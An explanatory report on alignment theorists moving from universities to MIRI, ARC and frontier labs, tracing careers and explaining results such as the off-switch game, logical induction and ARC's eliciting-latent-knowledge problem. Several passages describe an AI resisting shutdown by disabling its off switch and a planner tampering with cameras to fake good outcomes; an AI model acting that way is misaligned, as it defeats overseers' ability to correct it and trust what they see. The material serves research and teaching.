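# Alignment researchers who leave doctoral programs and academic posts for nonprofits and AI labs

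## What universities do for alignment theory and how people leave

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. Alignment theory is its conceptual and mathematical side, and consists of definitions, models and proofs about what it would take for an AI system's goals and reasoning to match those intentions. Other alignment research consists of experiments on existing AI systems, and many researchers do both.

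Since about 2013, and more often since 2020, alignment researchers have left doctoral programs and university posts for nonprofits and AI companies. In most sciences, universities are where people write, examine and teach theory, so the departures may have weakened universities in that role. It is hard to tell whether they have, because no public dataset appears to follow alignment researchers through their careers, although large ones cover AI researchers in general. An answer has to draw on several kinds of partial evidence.

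### An example: the off switch

If an AI system misbehaves, people will want to turn it off. A system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, even without a survival instinct, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this informal argument into a game between a human and a robot. The robot has a plan but is unsure what it is worth to the human. It can carry out the plan immediately, without consulting the human, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the plan and wait for the human to either permit it or press the switch.

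Suppose a robot's plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a human who judges correctly permits the good plan and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A robot that maximises value for the human therefore leaves its off switch working. If the robot is instead certain that the plan is worth +10, and the human presses the switch by mistake one time in ten, waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 10, so the robot disables the switch. The result depends on the robot being unsure of the human's preferences and the human being reasonably good at acting on them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

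Hadfield-Menell and his three co-authors worked at the University of California, Berkeley, but the problem came from outside academia. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and three co-authors had posed it in "Corrigibility", a 2015 workshop paper. They wanted an agent that accepts shutdown and otherwise does its work. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares's group managed was an agent indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

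Objections to the Berkeley result followed quickly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that a shutdown button is a last resort and should work even when the programmers have made serious mistakes in specifying the system's beliefs or rewards. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the robot in the game is already trying to serve the human, which nobody knows how to guarantee. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop in a series linked to Soares's institute, extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all of the 2015 paper's criteria across a broad class of decision problems, and proposes using several reward functions in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of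 the task.

Philosophers have also taken up the problem. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the existing theorems need substantial extra assumptions before they support fears of a catastrophe, and that the technical solutions substantially reduce performance. A theorist who leaves a university may still take part in this discussion, since some of it began and continued outside universities.

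### Who employs alignment theorists

Outside universities, alignment researchers work at nonprofits, meaning independent research charities, and at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was among the first groups to work on the risks of machine intelligence, in the early 2000s. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for alignment strategies that companies could adopt now and that would still work on far more capable systems. Redwood Research does more experimental work, including on how to prevent harm from a model that may be unsafe. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, which applies algebraic geometry to statistical learning, to study how neural networks learn and generalise.

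The main frontier labs in this report, OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), have all employed alignment researchers, mostly for empirical work. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, says in its guide *AI safety technical research* that theoretical jobs are scarcer than empirical ones. It guesses that most junior theoretical jobs are in academia, many of them doctoral places.

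### The university channel

Through universities, an idea can become a thesis, a peer-reviewed paper, a course and the research program of new professors. This process begins when a department admits a doctoral student and a professor agrees to advise them. The advisor commits, at least in principle, to reading the student's next draft, while a blog post may have a thousand readers who have made no such commitment. The degree takes four to six years, and 80,000 Hours says its main benefit is practice in setting and carrying out one's own research agenda. 80,000 Hours also warns that many students find a doctorate isolating and that how much they learn depends on the supervisor.

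Universities also require a doctoral student to write a thesis. Stanford University's *Graduate Academic Policies and Procedures* lists the formal stages as candidacy, which is the university's permission to proceed to the dissertation, then an oral examination and a dissertation reading committee. The student has to finish the argument and defend it before examiners who may not share the student's reasons for caring about the problem. Forum readers, by contrast, can skip a long proof without consequence, and a company can drop a project halfway or keep the result private.

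Students usually submit parts of the thesis for peer review, and people in the field disagree about how valuable that is. The Alignment Journal is a new peer-reviewed journal for alignment research, and its organisers argued for peer review in April 2026. They wrote that posts and preprints spread fast, but experts closely examine little besides the most popular work. They also criticised the established venues, saying that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature, and that machine-learning conferences favour short-term gains in capability and rely on rushed reviewers.

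In a 2018 announcement quoted on the EA Forum, the founders of the Alignment Forum said they had chosen a website for technical discussion over a journal because it could review work faster and more comprehensively. In a discussion of *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, a commenter with several peer-reviewed physics papers recalled only one useful remark from a reviewer, which was about a typo. Acceptance does reliably produce a permanent, citable version of the work, in a form that university hiring committees recognise.

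An author no longer needs a university to get this. The Alignment Journal's parent organisation is a nonprofit, and its senior editors include Daniel Murfet of Timaeus as well as professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London. The journal seeks claims whose significance survives "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", and the off-switch theorems fit this description. But several of the people who judge submissions hold university posts, so a shortage of professors would affect the journal too.

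University courses introduce the off-switch problem to students who had never heard of it and enrolled for the credit or out of curiosity, while people who read forum posts about it mostly already follow the subject. Nonprofits also run courses, and 80,000 Hours recommends several to beginners, but beginners have to look for them.

Some graduates eventually become advisors and admit students. Under the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Faculty Appointments*, a new professor normally has up to seven years to earn tenure. Once tenure is granted, the university can end the appointment only for cause or in a financial emergency, and its later reviews must respect the freedom to pursue "novel, unpopular, or unfashionable lines of inquiry". A researcher at a company or a nonprofit may have as much freedom day to day, but a manager or a funder can withdraw it. Senior people there also train newcomers,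 sometimes very well, but they cannot award the doctorate, which 80,000 Hours calls "pretty much required" for an academic career in theory.

### Ways of leaving

People leave this channel in several ways, and the ways differ mostly in how easily a person can come back.

A dual appointment, in which someone holds university and company posts at once, is the easiest arrangement to undo. Benjamin Van Roy, for example, is a professor at Stanford and leads a team at Google DeepMind. Dual appointments are hard to measure because job titles don't show how people divide their week. Official lists can also miss people, since Michigan State University's *Dual Appointments Policy Frequently Asked Questions* (2019), for example, exempts professors on sabbatical. Consulting is a smaller commitment. Stanford's *Consulting and Other Outside Professional Activities* permits a capped number of days, provided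 the professor still meets a full-time obligation to the university.

A leave of absence is a fixed period away during which a professor keeps the university post. Under the University of California's *Leaves of Absence/Other Leaves Without Pay*, such a leave lasts at most a year. The university can renew it, though not indefinitely, and normally only for professors with tenure or its equivalent. The professor can return easily, but the department has to manage without their teaching in the meantime. The University of Wisconsin-Madison College of Engineering's *Leave of Absence Policy* (2014) is stricter. It normally rules out leave for anyone who has accepted an outside offer, and when the college makes an exception, it gives the department no extra positions to cover the classes.

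Professors who resign lose tenure, but the University of Wisconsin-Madison College of Engineering allows a tenured professor to return within two years without a new tenure review if a position is open, the department supports the request and the dean approves. A professor who has resigned from Wisconsin can also continue for a year to oversee students who are close to finishing. The University of Illinois Graduate College lets former tenured professors serve on doctoral committees for up to five years if their old department asks.

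Someone who finishes a doctorate and then takes a job outside academia has no post to return to, but can still use the degree to apply for a professorship years later. Competing applicants will have spent those years publishing and teaching, so the person's chances depend heavily on whether the employer allowed open publication.

Of those who leave, doctoral students who take a job before finishing the degree usually have the hardest time returning once any leave has run out. Stanford University's *5.3.1 Leaves of Absence* allows students up to a year away at a time, and normally two years in total, if the degree program agrees. Students who return within the approved period do not have to apply for reinstatement, but the time limit on candidacy keeps running while they are away. Under Stanford's *5.4.1 Program Discontinuation and Reinstatement*, students who withdraw have to apply for reinstatement,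 and the program may refuse. It may consider how long they were away, what they did in that time, and whether it can still support them. A CV rarely shows whether a student has withdrawn or is on leave.

### What "thinning" could mean

The claim that departures have thinned the university channel combines three claims. The first is that universities have fewer people working on alignment theory than they otherwise would. Headcounts by employer over several years are evidence on this. The second is that universities have fewer advisors in the field, which could do more lasting damage because each advisor trains a succession of students. Testing this requires finding out who supervises theses on the subject and how many students they take, since a total headcount doesn't separate professors from first-year students. The third is that less theoretical work appears in the open, where anyone can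 check it and build on it. Testing this requires counting papers and theses and judging their content.

A single departure can affect the three differently. A theorist who moves from a university to ARC and publishes every result reduces the number of people at universities but not the supply of open work. A professor with a dual appointment still counts as a person at a university and as an advisor, but may take one student instead of four. When a doctoral student joins a frontier lab to do confidential work, universities lose no advisors that year but may have one fewer a decade later.

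Comparisons between leavers and stayers can easily mislead because of selection effects, which are differences that existed before anyone moved but can look like results of the move. Suppose people who join companies go on to write less theory than classmates who stayed. The job may be the cause, but students who already preferred building systems to proving theorems are also more likely to accept such a job, and they might have written little theory anywhere. Conversely, if labs hire the strongest theorists, leavers may keep outpublishing stayers even when the job has halved their output. Records from before the move help separate these explanations, as do natural experiments, in which an event outside the researchers' control takes professors away from some students but not from similar ones.

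The loss from a departure depends on what the person would have done if they had stayed. They might never have become a professor. 80,000 Hours points out that many technical jobs in alignment do not require a doctorate, so some students may have seen the degree as a way into a lab, and others might have gone into ordinary software work if no alignment job had come up. Suppose that one early leaver in five would have become an advisor. Universities would then lose one future advisor for every five departures, or less than one if departments give some of the vacant places to students with the same interests. That advisor might have supervised a dozen theses, so the loss need not be small, but some of the five will also publish, review papers and train newcomers in their new jobs, which reduces the loss.

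## Career records of theorists who went to MIRI, ARC and DeepMind

Two theoretical papers from September 2016 identify people who did alignment theory outside universities and whose careers can be followed. Five researchers at MIRI wrote the first, on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A doctoral student at the Australian National University (ANU) and two MIRI researchers wrote the second, on how agents can learn to predict one another. Jessica Taylor worked on both, so the papers have seven authors in total. All seven were productive theorists, so they are a poor sample for estimating how many people give up theory after leaving a university. Their records are more useful for checking whether theory written outside universities still reached journals, theses and students.

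### Logical induction

Under standard probability theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why someone who has not finished calculating cannot be expected to meet this requirement. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. That follows from arithmetic alone, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not worked out the digit would do better to give it a probability of one in ten.

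Garrabrant and his co-authors treat probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence is a share that pays $1 if true and nothing if false, and a reasoner who gives the sentence a probability of 50% will buy or sell the share at 50 cents. Every day a slow process of deduction proves a few more sentences, and the reasoner adjusts the prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited sum. A strategy is efficient if a computer can work it out in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

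Suppose a reasoner keeps offering 30 cents for a share that pays $1 if the nth digit of pi is a 7, for larger and larger n. A trader can sell it one share for every digit. About one share in ten pays out, so the trader collects 30 cents a share, pays out 10 cents on average, and is about $200 ahead after a thousand digits. A very short program could run this strategy forever, so a logical inductor has to move its price towards 10 cents, and it does so well before anyone can compute the digits.

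The paper also contains an algorithm that meets this standard. It pools the traders into one firm, limits what each can lose, and sets each day's prices so that the firm gains almost nothing. If one trader kept winning, their money would come to dominate the firm and the firm would win too, which the prices prevent. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power, does not make decisions, and has mostly long-run guarantees. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Critch co-wrote, adds that the theory puts no upper limit on what a reasoner with finite resources can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs.

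### The five authors

| Author | Doctorate | Before MIRI | After the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | Mathematics, UCLA | Doctoral student | Left MIRI in 2024 to work independently |
| Andrew Critch | Mathematics, UC Berkeley | Stock trader | Moved to UC Berkeley in 2017; now mainly runs a company |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Began one in logic at UC Berkeley, then took leave | Doctoral student | Joined MIRI in 2017; now works on human intelligence enhancement |
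| Nate Soares | None in MIRI's biography | Software engineer at Google | President of MIRI |
| Jessica Taylor | None; master's degree from Stanford | Master's student | Left MIRI; writes independently, partly on decision theory |

Benson-Tilsen is the only one of the five who is known to have interrupted a doctorate. According to MIRI's *Our Team*, he helped write the paper before he joined the staff, and he was on leave from Berkeley while he worked at MIRI. In *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*, a profile on a funding site, he now describes his alignment work in the past tense. Garrabrant finished his degree before he started at MIRI. MIRI announced that plan in *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015) and reported his arrival that December. Critch left academic mathematics two years before MIRI hired him, taking leave from a postdoctoral post in Ohio to build a nonprofit that runs workshops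 on reasoning.

MIRI's other hires from this period follow a similar pattern. Patrick LaVictoire had a Berkeley doctorate in mathematics and had worked in industry. Mihály Bárász, a former Google engineer, accepted a post in 2015 but deferred it. MIRI (2017) announced in March of that year that two more researchers had joined, both from Google. This evidence suggests that MIRI took few students out of unfinished degrees. But it employed at least three mathematicians with doctorates, who could have applied for university posts and might eventually have become advisors.

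The main result went through academic review in a much shorter form than the full paper, a preprint of more than 120 pages. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) presented a fifteen-page version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, at TARK, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge. That length is enough for reviewers to judge the definition and the main claims, but the appendices of the full paper contain about fifty pages of proofs.

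A logical inductor assigns probabilities but does not choose actions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) then addressed this gap, one of several, in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, which develops a theory of choice for agents that cannot work out every consequence of what they know. They also proved which strategies such agents can settle on when they play against each other. Abram Demski, a theorist at the nonprofit MIRI, wrote the paper with two researchers in Carnegie Mellon University's computer science department. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) uses the same pooling of traders for claims that neither proof nor observation will ever settle. It treats Garrabrant's method as a competitor and argues that the method is hard to extend beyond formal logic.

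### MIRI's privacy policy and the end of its theory team

In November 2018, Soares announced in MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most new results would stay inside the organisation unless someone specifically decided to release them. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about concepts such as optimisation, and he thought half-finished ideas about them were of little use to outsiders. Writing them up also took time, and he believed little time remained before AI became dangerous.

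Soares also worried that his research might help people build more powerful AI. He thought a theory of alignment should be shared as widely as possible if it was like interval arithmetic, which tracks the error in a calculation and makes computing more reliable but no faster. But it might instead resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. MIRI's researchers had reported that this worry made them shy away from promising ideas, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private.

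Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, it would get less feedback from visitors and outside scholars, and others could not build on work they had not seen. Universities are good at these things. But Soares had little enthusiasm for academic publishing, and complained that AI had no venue for papers that mainly made their authors less confused.

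One result that may have been lost this way concerns "tiling agents", the problem of how an agent can justify trusting successors that reason much as it does. Soares said in the same announcement that he had solved the original version and that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." Other theorists cannot check the claim without a proof.

Scott Garrabrant's page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists five preprints by him and various co-authors between 2018 and the end of 2024. They include *Embedded Agency*, on agents that are part of the world they reason about, and a paper on inferring the order of events in time. The last conference paper on the page is the 2017 TARK paper, and the only later journal article is on combinatorics and began as a preprint in 2010. This record suggests that Garrabrant kept producing public theory at MIRI but largely stopped submitting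 it for peer review. The privacy policy cannot fully explain this, since these papers were public and he could have submitted them. However, dblp can miss publications, particularly outside computer science.

MIRI's leaders later concluded that none of its research directions was promising enough to concentrate on, though they kept funding several. Early in 2024 they made public communication and policy their first priority. MIRI's *April 2024 newsletter* (2024) explains that they had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the development of the most advanced AI. In June MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, which included Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had set up the team but no longer expected such work to produce significant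 results soon enough. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or keeping it as an independent group that was legally part of MIRI and had its own restricted funding, but decided against both.

Demski described the consequences in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024). He had been out of work for a little over a month, and discussions about the team's future, followed by job and grant applications, had used up much of his research time that year. Tenure would have protected a professor in the same position, but few people get it, and a university might never have employed a whole group to work on these questions. Garrabrant carried on, and in December 2024 he and five co-authors posted a paper on causality between levels of abstraction.

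### The Australian National University group

The second paper came from a university group that already had its own theoretical research program. Marcus Hutter, a professor at ANU, studied idealised agents that learn to act well in any computable environment. In 2009 he listed the "grain of truth" problem among his field's open questions, and his student Jan Leike solved it with Taylor and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI.

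The problem arises when several agents try to learn each other's behaviour. Each agent starts with a set of strategies the others might use and updates its beliefs as it watches them. This works only if their actual strategies are in the set. But the others are learning too, so the set has to include the best responses to beliefs about the set itself.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose the only strategies are to cooperate until a fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect in every later round. A player who is unsure of the opponent's fixed round does best to cooperate until defection seems near and then defect first, which is another strategy of the same kind. If the set also includes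 tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside it. Before 2016, theorists had solutions only for small examples like this one, and several proofs that more ambitious combinations of requirements were impossible.

The solution relies on a reflective oracle, a device from earlier work by Fallenstein, Taylor and others. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, will output 1 with a probability above a given value. If the true probability equals that value, the oracle answers at random. This prevents a paradox when a program queries which output it is more likely to give and then gives the other one. In that case the oracle answers yes half the time and the program outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent.

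Leike and his co-authors used such an oracle to build a set that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs about the set. They also considered agents that do not know their environment either. If each agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, favoring those it believes more strongly in proportion to that belief, and acts for a while as if it were true, the agents approach an equilibrium in which none can gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. No ordinary computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, but the researchers showed that one can approximate it as closely as desired.

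Leike also included the solution in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), so a result that depended on a nonprofit's ideas became part of a university degree. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) treats the subject at much greater length and uses the same tools to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour.

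Leike then went to DeepMind, where his research subject changed. ML Anthology's *Legg, Shane*, a list of papers by one of DeepMind's founders, includes two experimental papers from 2017 and 2018 in which Leike and others trained AI systems from human judgments of their behaviour. Adam Gleave, who now runs the alignment nonprofit FAR AI, mentions in *Mentor Adam Gleave* that he worked with Leike at DeepMind. Leike later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team. He resigned in 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products, and then joined Anthropic.

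Tom Everitt took the same route from Hutter's group to DeepMind and remained a theorist. Lifeboat Foundation's *Tom Everitt, MSc* describes him as a doctoral student at ANU who specialised in AI safety. In late 2020 he founded a working group with Ryan Carey of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford. Other members came from Oxford and the University of Toronto. The group used diagrams of cause and effect to prove when an agent has an incentive to learn something or to control it. FHI credited the group with four papers in major AI conferences and journals soon after it began. Oxford professors Alessandro Abate and Michael Wooldridge co-wrote another of its papers in 2021. According to Everitt's *Tom Everitt*, he was still leading this research at Google DeepMind in 2025.

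The contrast between the two men makes it hard to attribute Leike's move away from theory to DeepMind alone, since they had the same advisor and joined the company within a few years of each other. Their interests may already have differed, which would be a selection effect, or DeepMind may have given them different jobs.

Hutter's own departure was probably a bigger loss to the university, because he was the advisor. On his website, *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, he dates his move to DeepMind to 2019 and says he is now an honorary professor at ANU. His news for 2018 lists doctoral scholarships and a postdoctoral position, both marked "postponed", without giving a reason. He published steadily with younger co-authors around the time of the move. ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus* lists conference papers from 2017 to 2019 with Everitt, Leike, Sultan Majeed, Michael Cohen and others, including work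 on exploration and a review of the AI safety literature.

Hutter has kept publishing. His textbook *Introduction to Universal AI* came out in 2024, and his dblp page lists two journal articles for 2025 as well as conference papers, one of them with Cohen, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. His case gives little support to the idea that theorists who join a frontier lab stop publishing, and more to the concern about advisors. It is unknown how many students he would have taken on after 2019, or how many he has supervised as an honorary professor.

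### The Alignment Research Center

ARC became a significant employer of theorists after 2020. Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, led its theory team. Mark Xu and Jacob Hilton were the only other permanent members when ARC advertised for people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science. Applicants did not need previous experience in alignment. The team wanted to train AI systems to report their internal beliefs honestly, a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge. ARC paused hiring in January 2024.

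ARC's researchers have come from several academic fields. Jacob Hilton completed a doctorate in set theory at the University of Leeds and worked at OpenAI before joining, according to his biography from MATS, a program that trains alignment researchers. He has also served as ARC's executive director. Eric Neyman, according to his MATS biography, was a doctoral student at Columbia University, where he studied how to combine and reward forecasts, a subject he called algorithmic Bayesian epistemology. Mike Winer was a physics postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton while working with ARC, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), whose author first met him at a workshop on AI and physics. ARC has also listed Winer as a full-time researcher.

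The three came from set theory, theoretical computer science and physics, not from university posts in alignment theory, and they might well have continued in those fields if they had stayed in academia. ARC's hiring therefore mostly added people to alignment theory. Universities may still have lost potential alignment researchers, since a set theorist or physicist with a professorship can change subject and bring students along, but without ARC the three might never have become interested in alignment.

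ARC's research also belongs to the same line of theory as logical induction. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) builds on a proposal by Christiano and others for estimating mathematical quantities without a full proof. The basic rule is to presume that two things are independent until someone gives an argument that they are connected. If half of a program's inputs meet one condition and a third meet another, the first estimate is that a sixth meet both, and an argument linking the conditions would change it. A logical inductor gives more weight to methods that have predicted well so far, whereas a heuristic estimator must base its estimate on the arguments it is given.

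Much of ARC's work appears on its blog, where posts credit visitors and outside collaborators as well as staff. One researcher wrote in 2025 that ARC was making theoretical progress faster than at any time since 2022. ARC has pointed readers to a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher, about the obstacles its program faces.

### Courses and students

Critch is the only logical induction author who went back to a university. In 2017 he left MIRI for UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where he worked full time as a research scientist until 2021. In autumn 2018 he helped teach a graduate course there on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence. Since 2022 he has spent about one day a week at the center and most of his time running a company. He had finished his doctorate before he left academia, which must have made the return easier. But research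 scientists are not professors and do not usually admit doctoral students, so he returned more as a teacher and co-author than as an advisor.

People outside universities have done much of the other teaching of this material. The *Logical Induction* index page on the discussion forum LessWrong links to a 2021 guide by Xu and a 2022 guide by Alex Flint for software engineers. Both are free and far shorter than the original paper.

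A more recent attempt to interest university mathematicians, Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), starts from another result with roots at MIRI. It describes a program called FairBot that plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and can read its opponent's code. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although they might seem likely to wait for each other forever. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, and the programs' own system of arithmetic can prove this. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 says that whenever a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can prove the statement itself. The system can therefore prove that both programs cooperate, so they do. Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein and three others proved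 this result, and several of them worked at MIRI or attended its workshops.

A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch proved a version for programs that only search proofs up to a certain length. Levine asks how long that limit has to be before two copies cooperate, and suggests that a newcomer could start by writing the search for two simple agents and recording the shortest limit at which they cooperate. He also discusses logical induction as a way for an agent to estimate, before it has found any proof, what an unfamiliar program will do.

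## Career records of doctoral students who went to OpenAI, Redwood and Anthropic

By 2018, OpenAI had hired at least two students who left doctoral programs without finishing, Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler. It had probably hired a third, Collin Burns, by 2023. MIRI seems to have hired few such students.

The careers of Olsson, Ziegler and Burns are easy to follow because Olsson and Ziegler recommended their route on a podcast and many researchers responded to a paper by Burns. A sample chosen this way leaves out students who left and disliked the job, or who never discussed it in public. Nobody has compared the three with similar classmates who stayed, and all three left before 2024, while the labs were much smaller. Their records can show what happened to a piece of research after its author moved, but not how often students leave or whether leaving changed what they worked on.

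### Olsson and Ziegler

Ziegler originally planned to do AI safety research in academia. Stanford admitted him to a doctoral program in machine learning, although his undergraduate research had been on proving that a file system would never lose data. He went on leave after two weeks. In the podcast episode *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), he explained that he had a lot of machine learning to catch up on and, more importantly, no research plan of his own that he expected to make a big difference. He also had a health scare in those weeks, which proved to be a false alarm.

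He took a few months off, then spent about six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI. He read one or two papers a day from a list of about fifty and rebuilt some of the systems they described. OpenAI and MIRI both offered him jobs. He chose OpenAI because he thought its safety team had the most promising approach, and because he could help with it without having to invent his own.

Olsson spent three years in a doctoral program in computational neuroscience at New York University. She found the work solitary and slow, and she had no particular result in mind. She would have left after two years, but the university was less generous with leave than Stanford, so she spent another year trying to make it work. She left with a master's degree and expected to end up in a dull data science job. Then she wrote to Greg Brockman of OpenAI, whom she knew slightly from MIT, and learned that the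 company was hiring software engineers. By late 2018 she had moved to Google Brain, where she studied adversarial examples, such as images changed too slightly for a person to care about but enough to make a classifier mislabel them.

Both went on to work on large experimental projects. Ziegler co-wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3. He later moved to Redwood Research and was the lead author of *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), an attempt to train a language model never to continue a story with someone getting hurt. Olsson joined Anthropic and co-wrote its 2021 and 2022 papers on training a helpful and harmless assistant.

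Neither Ziegler nor Olsson was working on alignment theory when they left, so the direct loss to that field was small. Ziegler might have taken it up at Stanford, but he said he did not yet have a research question to pursue. Olsson noted in the interview that some safety problems were ready for engineers, while others were still too unclear and needed a different kind of research. OpenAI was hiring people to work on the problems that were ready for engineers.

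### From ARC's question to a Berkeley paper

Burns is a better test because he was already doing alignment research at a university and had a theoretical question to work on. It came from ARC's December 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting AI systems to report their internal beliefs honestly.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* on the Alignment Forum quotes the report's main example. Developers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program then picks actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some of these actions tamper with the cameras so that the picture shows happy people whatever is really happening. The model may well represent the tampering internally, since it needs to do so to predict the picture, but nobody can see that from the picture. Rewarding the model for answers that people judge correct does not solve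 the problem, because a model that describes what a person watching the screen would believe gets the same reward.

ARC released the report as an online document, and university researchers read it. A group on an Oregon State University mailing list, for example, chose it for one of its regular Friday meetings.

Burns was a doctoral student at Berkeley, working with the professors Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt. He had already helped to create MMLU and MATH, two widely used tests of language models. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) came out a year after ARC's report and was accepted at ICLR 2023, a major machine-learning conference. Burns shared first authorship with Haotian Ye of Peking University, and Klein and Steinhardt were the other authors. The acknowledgements thank Paul Christiano of ARC.

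The Berkeley group changed the question to make it easier to study. ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, while Burns and his co-authors asked what would work on existing models. They kept one demanding requirement, that the method use no human judgments about which answers were true. A method that needs those judgments can't help with questions that people cannot answer.

### How the probe works

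A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between reading a text and producing an answer. A probe is a small formula that turns these numbers into a result between 0 and 1. Researchers usually train a probe on examples labeled with the correct answers. The Berkeley method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains the probe on pairs of opposite statements without marking which one is true.

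For the question "Are cats mammals?", the pair consists of the question followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and the question followed by "No" (x⁻). The model reads both, and the researchers record its activations. They then subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, because otherwise the probe could simply learn to recognise the last word. The probe p takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability that the statement is true. Training looks for the weights that make this quantity, averaged over all the questions, as small as possible:

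[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The part in square brackets is the consistency term. It is zero when the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to everything, so there is also a confidence term, the square of the smaller probability. It is small only if the probe assigns at least one of the statements a probability near zero. Used alone, it would reward a probe that assigned both a probability near zero.

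Here are four possible results for the question about cats:

| p("Yes") | p("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To get a single answer from the top row, the method averages 0.9 with 1 − 0.2 and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85. The bottom row has the same total, although that probe assigns a high probability to cats not being mammals. Training can therefore separate the statements into two groups but does not identify which group is true. The tests used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. The paper also describes how one could in principle decide without labels, using statements joined by "and", which are true only if both parts are.

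The group tested six language models: T5, UnifiedQA, T0, GPT-J, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The ten datasets covered film and product reviews, news topics, logical inference, story endings, questions about a passage and common sense. On average, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that made them choose each answer equally often, and a probe trained with the correct answers reached 83.7%. These averages leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Compared with asking directly, the probe did nearly 13 points better on T5 but 2 points worse on RoBERTa.

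A test with misleading prompts matters more than the four-point gain, which was measured on models that are now long out of date. The researchers placed a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model still seemed to represent the true answers when it gave false ones. However, the researchers noticed that a series of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual format alone may explain the drop. They did not test any model that was deliberately deceiving people.

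### The critique from DeepMind

Burns and his co-authors had argued that few features of a language model other than truth would pass the consistency test. Several people disputed this on forums and in preprints over the following year. The most thorough reply was *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), in which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proved that every yes-or-no property of a question passes the test. They thanked Burns for his comments.

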